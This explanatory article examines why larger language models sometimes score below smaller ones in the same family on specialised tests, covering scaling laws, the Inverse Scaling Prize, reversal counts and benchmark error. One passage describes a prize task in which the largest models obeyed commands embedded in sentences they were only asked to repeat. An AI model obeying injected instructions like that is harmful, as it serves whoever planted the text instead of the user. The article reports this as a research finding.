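# When larger language models score lower than smaller ones on specialised knowledge tests

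## What does it mean for a larger model to score below a smaller one in its family?

Developers of large language models usually release each generation in several sizes, and on most tests the larger sizes score higher. On some tests of specialised knowledge, though, accuracy rises up to a middle-sized model and then falls. In an invented example, a veterinary college gives all five sizes of a developer's model the same 200 multiple-choice questions on animal medicines. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores are 38%, 51%, 63%, 58% and 56%. The largest model costs far more to run than the middle one but gets 14 fewer questions right.

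Before the college concludes anything about size, it needs to know exactly what it has compared.

### Which model counts as larger

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. A "4B" model has four billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation, such as Qwen3 from Alibaba or Gemma 3 from Google. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a family more strictly, as models that share a training method and differ only in scale. Released families do not always meet that definition. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the smaller Qwen3 models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Comparing models within a released family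 therefore holds a lot constant, but size is seldom the only difference.

"Larger" can be ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them, so it has a total size and a smaller active size. The Gemma 4 family has four dense models and one MoE model with 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for all five on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The scores rise with total size (43.4, 58.6, 78.8, 82.3 and 84.3). In order of active size they are 43.4, 82.3, 58.6, 78.8 and 84.3, so the MoE model scores higher than two models with more active parameters.

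For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, total size looks like a better guide than active size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how well small classifiers could detect truth from a model's internal activity, and found that the Gemma 4 MoE model resembled a dense model from the same family with somewhat fewer total parameters. The Qwen Team found that its MoE models could match dense models while using a fifth as many active parameters. Neither result gives a conversion between MoE and dense sizes that holds for every test, so comparisons are cleanest among dense models.

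Most sizes also come in two versions, a base model and an instruction-tuned model. Developers train the base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow requests, which produces the instruction-tuned model. Many recent instruction-tuned models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Comparing a large base model with a small instruction-tuned one mixes the effect of size with the effect of tuning.

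Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. On a test with four options per question, the chance level is 25%, the average score from blind guessing. A score near chance gives little evidence of what a model knows, but one well below chance means that something leads the model to favour wrong answers.

### Reversals, peaks and other shapes

A₁, A₂ and so on are the accuracies of a family's models on the same questions, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Under monotonic scaling, no model scores below a smaller one. A reversal is any case in which a larger model scores below a smaller one in its family. An interior peak occurs when the best score belongs to neither the smallest nor the largest model, which requires at least three sizes. Inverse scaling means that performance keeps getting worse as models grow, while in U-shaped scaling it first falls and then recovers.

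| Pattern | Condition, for five sizes | Invented scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic scaling | A₁ ≤ A₂ ≤ A₃ ≤ A₄ ≤ A₅ | 38, 45, 51, 60, 66 |
| Reversal | Aⱼ < Aᵢ for at least one pair with i < j | 38, 51, 49, 60, 66 |
| Interior peak | A₂, A₃ or A₄ is higher than both A₁ and A₅ | 38, 51, 63, 58, 56 |
| Inverse scaling | A₁ > A₂ > A₃ > A₄ > A₅ | 66, 60, 51, 45, 38 |
| U-shaped scaling | A₁ > A₂ > A₃ < A₄ < A₅ (the low point may also be A₂ or A₄) | 60, 48, 41, 50, 64 |

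Every row except the first contains a reversal, so a reversal is weak evidence for any particular shape. Two sizes are enough to show a reversal, but an interior peak requires at least three. If an 8B model beats a 70B model from the same family, accuracy may have peaked between those sizes, may have been falling all along, or may recover at a larger size nobody tested. Even an interior peak, where a middle size scores highest, doesn't show that accuracy rises steadily and then falls. Scores of 38, 51, 47, 63 and 56 have an interior peak but zigzag.

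Published work uses these words less strictly. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, applies "inverse scaling" to pairs of sizes in which the larger model scores lower, which are reversals in the terms above. It found such pairs on organic chemistry and thermodynamics questions in three of its four families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses the phrase for accuracy that falls when the same model reasons for longer.

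### Why people expect the larger model to win

The expectation rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss changes with its size, its training data and the computation spent on training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data and computation are plentiful, loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

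L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 0.84. These gains are modest but regular over many orders of magnitude. A later form in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on kinds of text other than the training text. Loss on these was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with loss on the training text. On that evidence, a larger model should also predict a veterinary textbook better than a smaller one.

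It is reasonable to expect by default that a larger model will outscore a smaller one. When Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models partial solutions to mathematics and expert-level questions, larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones no matter how much help they were given.

But accuracy on one set of questions differs from loss. Loss averages over a vast amount of text, of which any specialised subject is a very small part, so it can fall while predictions about that subject stay the same. Multiple-choice marking adds another complication, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* In the common method they studied, the tester takes the probability the model gives to each option, rescales these to add up to one, and picks the highest. The model earns a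 mark only if that option is correct. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 may be right or wrong, depending on how the other 0.6 is split among the wrong options.

This is enough to make a larger model miss a question that a smaller one gets right. Suppose the small model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct option and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the wrong ones, so it answers correctly. The larger model assigns 0.40 to the correct option, but 0.45 to one wrong option and 0.10 and 0.05 to the others. It answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the correct answer is lower (−ln 0.40 is about 0.92, against 1.20 for the small model).

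Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters in real model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions showed a correlation above 0.75 between training computation and the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did once the wrong options were included in the calculation, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the link further. Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect, since a shift of probability between wrong options affects the score only when one of them can overtake the correct one. This doesn't make a decline likely, but it does mean that one can't be ruled out. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

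### Earlier work on tasks that get worse with size

The name "inverse scaling" dates from 2021. That year, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four model families, including GPT-3, on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 model replied with a remark about glass and reflections, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. The proposed reason was that larger models are better at imitating the human text they were trained on, including its errors.

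Two features of the test favoured small models. First, it counted evasive answers such as "No comment" as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers, which leaves more room for error. The multiple-choice version doesn't allow evasive answers, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model still did worse than the smallest. Second, the researchers had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which biased the remaining questions against that model. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and they had not filtered questions against it. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, truthfulness rose with size in every family. Imitation is the better explanation, at least for those models.

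One organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize told Communications of the ACM, in *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, that other examples were hard to find. In 2022 he and his colleagues offered money for them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers checked the submitted tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that entrants could not tailor them to the quirks of one model family. They also proposed four causes of inverse scaling.

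One cause is a strong prior, where memorised text overrides the instruction. When told to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more inclined to choose "fonder". A second cause is imitation of faults in the training data, which is also the problem in TruthfulQA. The winning task of this type used a logical inference that people often get wrong. A third cause is a distractor, an easier question within the task that a model may answer instead. When asked what a beagle is *not*, larger models tended to pick "dog". The last cause is a set of worked examples that are correct but misleading. In one task, every sensible bet in the examples happened to win, and larger models went on to judge bets by their outcomes instead of their odds.

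One winner, Prompt Injection, comes closest to showing performance peaking at an intermediate model size. It asked models to repeat or capitalise a sentence, even when the sentence contained a command. Small models could not do the task and mid-sized ones could, but the largest began to obey the command. McKenzie and colleagues call this pattern "inverted-U scaling".

Some of the downward trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM model, from 1B to 540B parameters. The largest had used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Scores on six tasks followed a U shape, falling and then rising with model size, while four kept getting worse and one improved throughout. Extending the distractor idea, they speculate that small models guess, medium ones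 solve the distractor, and large ones do the real task despite it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. With only four sizes, the rise can also depend on a single model's score.

The effect also varies between model families. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the eight sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same text, on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. Scores fell with size on both versions of TruthfulQA and three of the prize tasks. Four prize tasks showed no clear pattern, and scores rose on one that had won a prize for inverse scaling. The largest Pythia model has 12B parameters, so some of the declines may begin only at larger sizes.

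### Peaks on ordinary knowledge tests

Entrants had to supply plots showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on their task, so the prize tasks were in the contest because they showed the effect. They prove that performance can fall as models get larger, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The veterinary exam is different because its questions test what a candidate knows and contain no planted command or negation to trip a capable reader. Most people would expect larger models to do better on an ordinary knowledge test like this.

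Several things could explain why the third model scored highest there. The scores may differ by chance, since with 200 questions each has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 3.5 percentage points. The evaluation protocol, meaning everything the tester fixes in advance, from the prompt to the limit on answer length, may suit the middle model better than the largest. Answer extraction, the rule that picks out the answer to be marked from a model's output, may fail more often on the larger model's replies. The developer may have trained the sizes on different data or by different methods. Or the larger model may really contain less knowledge of animal medicines, which would depend on knowledge coverage, meaning how many of the subject's facts appear in its training data and how often.

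## Where have such reversals been reported, and how common are they?

Some reversals on specialist tests appear as single rows in a table of benchmark results. These are useful examples, but they don't show how common reversals are, because researchers tend to remark on a row only when it surprises them. Estimating frequency requires comparing every pair of model sizes in a family on many subjects and counting how often the smaller model scores higher.

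### Two cases from telecommunications

*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on what engineers need to know about telecoms networks. On questions about wireless equipment such as base stations and antennas, Qwen3-32B scored 73.04, while Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters, scored slightly lower at 70.80. This set has 3,725 open-ended questions, and a panel of three language models judged the answers on a five-point scale. The researchers work at ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, and built part of the test from product manuals and other company documents.

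That comparison uses total parameters. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, while Qwen3-32B is dense. The higher-scoring model is also the larger one when measured by active parameters, so there is no reversal.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that training data, particularly how much vendor documentation it contains, matters more here than the number of parameters. They present no evidence about what the models' training data contained, and other results in their table count against the idea. If the larger model had seen too few vendor manuals, it should also fall behind on wired and core-network products, but it leads on both (60.88 against 59.41, and 62.13 against 60.22). It also leads by eight points on general telecoms theory. Their explanation could hold only if wireless manuals in particular were scarce.

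The larger model did far worse on two of the practical tasks. Qwen3-32B scored 84.71 and Qwen3-235B scored 45.54 at choosing a software tool and filling in its settings. At writing a repair plan for a network fault, they scored 15.02 and 4.67 respectively. The researchers marked these tasks by exact match, so a sound answer in the wrong form earned nothing, and the gaps may be due more to formatting than to knowledge. Xiao and colleagues attribute the first gap to architecture, but they wrongly describe Qwen3-235B as dense. The test included only two sizes of Qwen3, so these results can't show that scores peak at an intermediate size.

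In *TeleResilienceBench*, Gajjar, Ojo and Shah (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on questions about 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks. The 4B model scored 3.3%, the 9B model 5.6% and the 27B model 4.4%. The middle-sized model scored highest, but the test doesn't measure knowledge in the usual way. The researchers gave each question to a weak model, Qwen3.5 2B, and kept only the questions it got wrong. They cut off its written reasoning about halfway through and asked another model to continue it and give an answer. The score is the share of these questions that the second model answered correctly.

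The 3GPP questions ask which 3GPP group wrote a given passage. The three percentages match 3, 5 and 4 correct answers out of 90, so the highest score is only one correct answer above the next highest. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that extra size may make a model slightly more likely to follow the flawed reasoning. Their figures don't support this, since the 9B and 27B models both repeated the weak model's wrong answer 16.7% of the time.

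Scores on the other topics change with size in different ways. On questions about radio-network software, they again peak at 9B (17.0, 23.4 and 19.1). On 6G they fall with size (27.8, 24.7 and 20.6), and on fault logs they rise (4.7, 14.0 and 17.4). The averages over all seven topics barely change (16.9, 17.4 and 17.6). Size seems to make little difference to recovery in this family, and the 3GPP peak is probably noise.

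### A count across four model families

*On the Limits of Scale*, by a team from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, reports a systematic search for reversals in models that handle images as well as text. The team tested 19 models: six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, for a total of 558,334 answers.

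The most relevant of the benchmarks here are MMMU, ScienceQA and BLINK. MMMU has university-level questions with diagrams, charts or other images, in subjects such as pathology and corporate finance. ScienceQA has school questions in natural and social science. BLINK has visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge, such as finding the missing piece of a picture. The models ran with thinking mode off, and for most multiple-choice questions the prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter.

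For each pair of sizes, the team looked at discordant questions, which one model answers correctly and the other does not. All other questions add equally to both scores, so the whole gap in accuracy comes from the discordant ones. For example, ScienceQA has 71 questions on basic economic principles. Gemma 3 4B alone answered 31 of them correctly, and Gemma 3 27B alone answered 3. The smaller model therefore has a net lead of 28 questions out of 71, or 39.4 percentage points.

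The accuracies also don't show the split between the two kinds of discordant question. A net lead of five questions is some evidence of a real difference if the split is 5 to 0, but almost none if it is 50 to 45.

The team counted a reversal when a category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more of them correctly than the larger one. By that rule, there were 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Because the minimum lead is a fixed number of questions, the rule is stricter for smaller categories. A lead of five questions is 25 percentage points in a category of 20 but less than half a point in the largest category, which has 1,109. Raising the minimum lead to ten leaves 132 reversals, and raising it to 20 leaves 21.

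The larger model scored higher, as expected, in 74.8% of comparisons, and by at least five questions in 47.9%. In the remaining quarter, the two models tied or the smaller one scored higher, usually by fewer than five questions.

How common reversals look depends heavily on the unit of counting. Every row in this table uses the same data and the same thresholds.

| Unit of counting | With a reversal | Total | Share |
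|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest against largest model in one category (three families) | 9 | 666 | 1.4% |
| Any two sizes in one category | 375 | 10,434 | 3.6% |
| All sizes of one family in one category | 171 | 888 | 19% |
| One category, across all four families | 115 | 222 | 52% |

Reversals are rare when two model sizes are chosen in advance and compared on one subject. Comparing every size in a family turns up a reversal about a fifth of the time, partly because a family of eight sizes contains 28 pairs. Searching a whole results table for a subject on which some larger model did worse nearly always turns one up.

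Reversals were most common on visual puzzles, making up 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, compared with 2.3% on MMMU and 1.2% on ScienceQA. On the larger of MMMU's two question sets (10,500 questions), overall accuracy rises with each increase in model size in all four families. Whole-benchmark reversals do occur elsewhere, including in developers' own reports. *On the Limits of Scale* notes that the Qwen3-VL technical report gives scores of 88.4, 84.9 and 80.5 for the 2B, 4B and 8B models on an object-counting test.

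In 87% of the 171 cases where a model family showed a reversal in some category, its scores both rose and fell as size increased. Molmo 2 accounts for 20 of the roughly 22 exceptions, and its scores could not do both because it has only two sizes. Among families with three or more sizes, then, scores very rarely just fall as size increases.

### How many of the 375 could be chance?

If two models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either one, so the smaller model can come out ahead by chance, as a fair coin sometimes lands heads seven times out of nine. The team therefore calculated a p-value for each reversal, which is the probability of a result favouring the smaller model at least that strongly if the two were equally good. The p-value was below 0.05 for 133 of the 375 reversals.

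That figure is too high, because the team searched 10,434 comparisons and then tested those in which the smaller model came out ahead, and a search that large produces many small p-values by chance. To account for this, the team applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Correcting for the 375 reported cases leaves 54 reversals, but correcting for all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16, which is the fairer figure because it accounts for the whole search. By the same standard, the larger model was ahead in 2,478 comparisons.

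In 183 of the 375 cases originally counted, the smaller model's net lead was only five to seven questions, and none of these remained after either correction.

The published counts are enough to identify the 16 surviving reversals. Nine come from BLINK, four from a broad image test called MMT-Bench, and one from a yes-or-no test of recognising what is in a picture. The other two involve Gemma 3 on ScienceQA. One is the economics result, and the other is on 41 questions about the motion and energy of particles, where the 12B model scored 95.1% and the 27B model 51.2%. None of the 115 reversals on MMMU, the university-level test, is among the 16.

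Some of the MMMU reversals may still be real. Many MMMU subjects have fewer than 100 questions, too few for a modest difference to pass such a strict test. As further support, the team points out that thirteen categories, including organic chemistry, thermodynamics and investment, showed reversals in at least three of the four families.

This support is weak for organic chemistry. On questions that only one model in a pair answered correctly, InternVL3.5 8B beat the 14B model 52 to 37, Molmo 2 4B beat the 8B model 42 to 30, and Gemma 3 12B beat the 27B model 43 to 38. None of these cases, nor the other two in organic chemistry, both from InternVL3.5, reaches p < 0.05 even before any correction. The subject has 322 questions, so two models of similar ability will often end up five questions apart. One family has 28 pairs of sizes and another has 15, which gives this many chances to happen.

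Rerunning the same test can also move a lead by more than five questions. The team repeated six of the strongest BLINK cases on different hardware, using the same prompts and again having each model choose its most probable token at every step. The smaller model stayed ahead in all six, but its net lead shifted by as much as 11 questions. It also stayed ahead in 11 further runs with the answer options reordered. The strongest cases are therefore reliable, but a lead of five or six questions could disappear on a second run.

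### Interior peaks in specialist subjects

The published tables also show which reversals are interior peaks, where a mid-sized model scores highest. In pathology, Gemma 3 12B led the 27B model by seven questions. The tables list every lead of five or more questions, but none for the 4B model over the 27B. The 4B model was therefore at most four questions ahead of the 27B, so the 12B model must have scored highest. The same reasoning gives the shapes below for subjects in medicine, agriculture, chemistry and finance.

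| Subject | Questions | Comparison | Discordant questions won (smaller–larger) | Shape across the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 100 | Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B | 14–1 | Interior peak at 4B |
| Pathology | 33 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 7–0 | Interior peak at 12B |
| Plant pathology | 266 | InternVL3.5 14B and 30B | 32–25 | Drop at 30B, then a rise at 38B |
| Organic chemistry | 322 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 43–38 | Interior peak at 12B |
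| Corporate finance | 131 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 25–16 | Interior peak at 12B |
| Investment | 119 | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 31–18 | Low point at 12B |
| Basic economics (school level) | 71 | Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 31–3 | Falls at every step |

The best example of an interior peak in a specialist subject comes from the medical images in MMT-Bench. Qwen3-VL has six sizes, and the 4B model beat all four larger ones by 12 or 13 points. All four differences remain statistically significant after correction for 375 cases, but not after correction for 10,434. They amount to one finding because they all depend on the 4B model's answers. If that model did well on these 100 questions by chance, all four differences would be inflated.

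Gemma 3 shows reversals in eight MMMU subjects. Its 12B model scored highest of the three sizes in five of them and lowest in the other three. This looks more like random variation, or strengths that vary by subject, than the effect of one ideal size for specialist knowledge.

The team favours the explanation that models have varying strengths. Its main example is InternVL3.5's scores on Mechanics of Materials, an engineering subject in MMMU. From the 1B model to the 241B model, the scores are 27.6, 48.3, 44.8, 31.0, 51.7, 58.6, 62.1 and 27.6. The largest model scores the same as the smallest. The 38B model correctly answers ten questions that the 241B model gets wrong, and the reverse never happens.

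But this category has only 29 questions, so the scores represent between 8 and 18 correct answers. The zigzag disappears on MMMU's larger set of 364 questions on the same subject, where no pair of InternVL3.5 sizes meets the five-question threshold for a reversal. Five questions out of 364 is 1.4 points, so no smaller model can have led a larger one by more than about a point.

### Architecture, size gaps and step-by-step answers

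The four families include several MoE models, and treating these as larger than dense models with more active parameters could create reversals. The team therefore repeated the count in three ways. With dense models only, 193 reversals remained, about 3.5% of the comparisons. When the larger model had to have at least twice the total parameters, 326 of 9,768 comparisons were reversals (3.3%). When it had to have at least twice the active parameters, 239 of 8,214 were reversals (2.9%). The comparisons that this last rule removed had a reversal rate of 6.1%, so the choice of size measure inflates the count but accounts for only part of it.

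Differences in image processing don't explain the remaining reversals. The three Gemma 3 models use the same image-processing component with the same weights, yet their reversal rate, 3.9%, is close to the overall figure.

The way the models had to answer made a much bigger difference. The team reran all 375 cases with both models prompted to think step by step. The smaller model kept a net lead of at least five questions in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least five in 101, and neither led by that much in the other 178. The smaller model's median net lead fell from eight questions to zero.

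This happened partly because the larger models improved, by 5.2 percentage points on average, and partly because the smaller ones got worse, by 3.9 points. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost to the smaller ones.

The new prompt may not account for all of the change. The team had selected comparisons in which the smaller model did unusually well, so its lead would tend to shrink in any rerun. They repeated the original prompt only for the six BLINK cases, so there is no way to separate the two effects in the others.

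Few of the reversals on knowledge tests persisted when the models wrote out their reasoning. Only 8 of the 105 cases on MMMU's larger question set and 2 of the 17 on ScienceQA did, compared with about 42% on BLINK. In 41 of the 105 MMMU cases, the larger model moved clearly ahead. Gemma 3 supplied most of the interior peaks in the table above, but only 2 of its 26 reversals persisted on any benchmark. When a model can write out its reasoning, reversals on specialist questions are therefore likely to be much rarer than the original count suggests.

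The team also checked whether the larger models' errors were real or came from faulty questions or marking. They gave GPT-5.4 a sample of 1,300 questions that the smaller model had answered correctly and the larger one had not, without saying which model was which. It classed 97.4% as genuine errors. Three of the researchers then labelled 127 of these questions, and by majority they judged 84.3% to be genuine errors and the other 15.7% to be ambiguous or wrongly marked. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the majority found a case where the larger model had given the right answer in the wrong format.

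The doubtful questions were partly concentrated in the knowledge-heavy benchmarks, where the official answer is sometimes disputable. The check also covered only questions that the smaller model answered correctly and the larger one got wrong. It shows that most of the larger model's mistakes on these questions were real, but that would be true even if the two models were equally good and the smaller one had scored higher by chance.

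The team cautions that size is seldom the only difference between models in a family, and that a larger model may also have seen more of the test questions during training. They suggest that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong options on knowledge questions, but they didn't test this. They write that isolating the effect of size would require training models of several sizes with the same fully published recipe.

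### Specialist tests on which larger models do better

Larger models usually score higher on text-only medical questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 questions, and the larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The lead was 13.4 points on MedBullets, which has clinical cases for doctors preparing for the US licensing exam, and 10.8 points on MedMCQA, which tests single medical facts. It was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model is given a study's abstract and has to judge what it supports. These results suggest that size helps most when the test doesn't supply the information and the model has to rely on knowledge from its training.

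The exceptions come from DeepSeek, whose smaller model, V4 Flash, scored 77.8% on PubMedQA against 76.0% for V4 Pro and led by a point on MedBullets. Those leads amount to nine questions out of 500 and three out of 303. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute the narrow gap to Flash being a faster variant and not a much smaller model, though their own table lists 284 billion parameters for Flash and 1.6 trillion for Pro.

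Some of the other pairs aren't families in the sense used here. Meta's pair is Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, which is from the next generation, so newer training may account for part of the lead. The sizes of the larger OpenAI and Qwen models are undisclosed. When Nananukul and Kejriwal replaced those two with open models of known size, the average lead fell to 7.2 points.

The two models in one of the substitute pairs scored almost the same. Qwen3.5 9B and the 35B model, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, tied on the US licensing questions, and the 9B answered one more PubMedQA question correctly. The 4B and 27B versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, give a cleaner comparison. The 27B scored higher on all four tests, with 84.7% overall against 78.1% for the 4B.

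Multiple-choice questions may also understate the gap between smaller and larger models. On the three tests where the researchers could remove the answer options, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it widened in all six pairs. Because each pair includes only two sizes, the study can't show whether a model of intermediate size would outscore both.

Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested the same three sizes of Gemma 3 that produced so many peaks on image questions. Their benchmark, *MatSciBench*, takes materials science problems from ten university textbooks and asks for a number or formula instead of a multiple-choice answer. On the 1,025 problems without images, the 4B, 12B and 27B models scored 12.4%, 22.9% and 38.8%. Scores rose with each increase in size in all six fields of the subject, including failure mechanisms and manufacturing processes. Qwen2.5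 also scored higher at 32B than at 7B in every field, with overall scores of 44.9% and 26.8%.

On the 364 MMMU questions about Mechanics of Materials, by contrast, Gemma 3 4B had scored slightly higher than the 12B model, with 73 questions that only the 4B model answered correctly and 68 that only the 12B model did. Besides the difference in format, most of the textbook problems need calculation as well as knowledge, so a larger model that reasons better could score higher on them even if it knew no more about materials.

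Heim, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *How do Scaling Laws Apply to Knowledge Graph Engineering Tasks?*, compared more model sizes on technical tasks that test skill more than factual knowledge. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of items and links, and the tasks included repairing faulty files and turning plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers tested 26 open models from 11 families, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. They ran each version of each task 50 times per model, which averages out the randomness in sampled answers.

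Scores generally rose with size, and the largest model in a family was typically the best. Larger models sometimes scored below the next size down, but the next size up usually did at least as well as the model before the drop. Heim and colleagues advise anyone choosing a model to also test the next sizes up and down in the same family.

The pattern did not hold for one task, in which models had to find the item in a small graph with the most links pointing to it. Heim and colleagues averaged the scores within four size bands that mixed the model families. When the models read the graph in a file format called Turtle, the averages from the smallest band to the largest were 0.05, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.01, which peaks in the third band. When they read it in XML, the averages were 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.57, which is a U shape. Changing only the file format therefore changed the apparent effect of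 size.

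## How often would chance alone put the peak at an intermediate size?

If all the models in a family are equally good at a subject, an intermediate size will usually get the best score. Suppose five sizes know the same amount about animal medicines. Their scores on any one exam will still differ a little by chance, and each model is equally likely to score highest. Three of the five are intermediate sizes, so one of them will get the best score 60% of the time.

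If K models of different sizes are equally good, the probability that an intermediate size scores highest is (K − 2)/K, ignoring ties. That gives 33% for three sizes, 50% for four and 75% for eight. A longer exam narrows the gaps between the scores but doesn't lower these probabilities, because some model still has to score highest. Reversals, where a larger model scores lower than a smaller one, are even more likely. Only one of the 120 possible orders of five scores rises at every step, so five equally good models show at least one reversal more than 99% of the time.

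The models in a real family are seldom all equally good, because the smallest usually score well below the rest. The calculation matters most when accuracy rises with size and then levels off. If the three largest models are equally good and the others are far behind, chance puts the peak at an intermediate size two times out of three. The veterinary college's scores (38, 51, 63, 58 and 56) could easily come from such a family, so the peak itself is poor evidence that the largest model is worse. The size of the drop after the peak is more informative, once the college knows how large a drop chance can produce.

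Chance affects the result through the questions the college happened to ask, the answers the models happened to give, and the training runs that produced the models. The college can reduce the first effect by writing more questions and the second by asking each question several times. It can't reduce the third, because only the developer can retrain the models.

### Chance in the questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the tester could have used. A model that would get a share p of the whole pool right will score somewhat above or below p on any n questions from it. The standard error of its accuracy is

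√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of the time the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. For the college's middle model, with 63% on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 70%.

A difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score, since both can be off. If the errors are independent, it is

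√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the difference between the middle and largest models' scores is 4.9 points. The drop from 63% to 56% is 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

A real improvement can look like a decline on a 200-question test. Suppose the larger of two models would answer 60% of the whole question pool correctly and the smaller one 58%. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference is again 4.9 points, so the two-point gain is 0.4 standard errors, and the larger model scores lower about a third of the time. With 800 questions that happens about 21% of the time, and with 2,000 about 10%.

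These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because when two models take the same exam, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. It found that when two models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference was usually close to that of a single score. For the college, that means about 3.5 points instead of 4.9. The two-point gain would then look like a loss 28% of the time, and the drop from 63% to 56% would be right at the usual threshold.

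But the college chose that pair after seeing the results, so the usual threshold is too lenient. A fairer comparison is with the gap between the highest and lowest scores of three equally good models. If their errors were independent, that gap would reach seven points about a third of the time. With the smaller standard error from Wang's rule, it would reach seven points about one time in nine. The results are therefore only weak evidence of a real decline. The college could get a firmer answer from a paired test on the discordant questions.

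This all assumes the questions are independent, and on specialist exams they often aren't. If ten questions concern the same drug, a model that has the drug's basic facts wrong may miss all ten. Miller gives a correction for such groups and applies it to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34.

Published standard errors may also leave out other kinds of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

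### Qwen3 on a small test and a large one

The Qwen Team's report on Qwen3 includes a case where a model of intermediate size scores highest, so we can use its scores to illustrate the arithmetic. They are only an example, since they date from 2025 and newer models do far better. The scores are for the base models on GPQA and on SuperGPQA, a much larger set of graduate-level questions.

| Qwen3 base model | GPQA (%) | Correct out of 198 | SuperGPQA (%) |
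|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.77 | 53 | 15.03 |
| 1.7B | 28.28 | 56 | 20.92 |
| 4B | 36.87 | 73 | 28.43 |
| 8B | 44.44 | 88 | 31.64 |
| 14B | 39.90 | 79 | 34.27 |
| 30B (MoE, 3B active) | 43.94 | 87 | 35.72 |
| 32B | 49.49 | 98 | 39.78 |
| 235B (MoE, 22B active) | 47.47 | 94 | 44.06 |

All eight GPQA scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond set, so the percentages can be converted back into counts. The 14B model got nine fewer questions right than the 8B, and the 235B model got four fewer right than the 32B.

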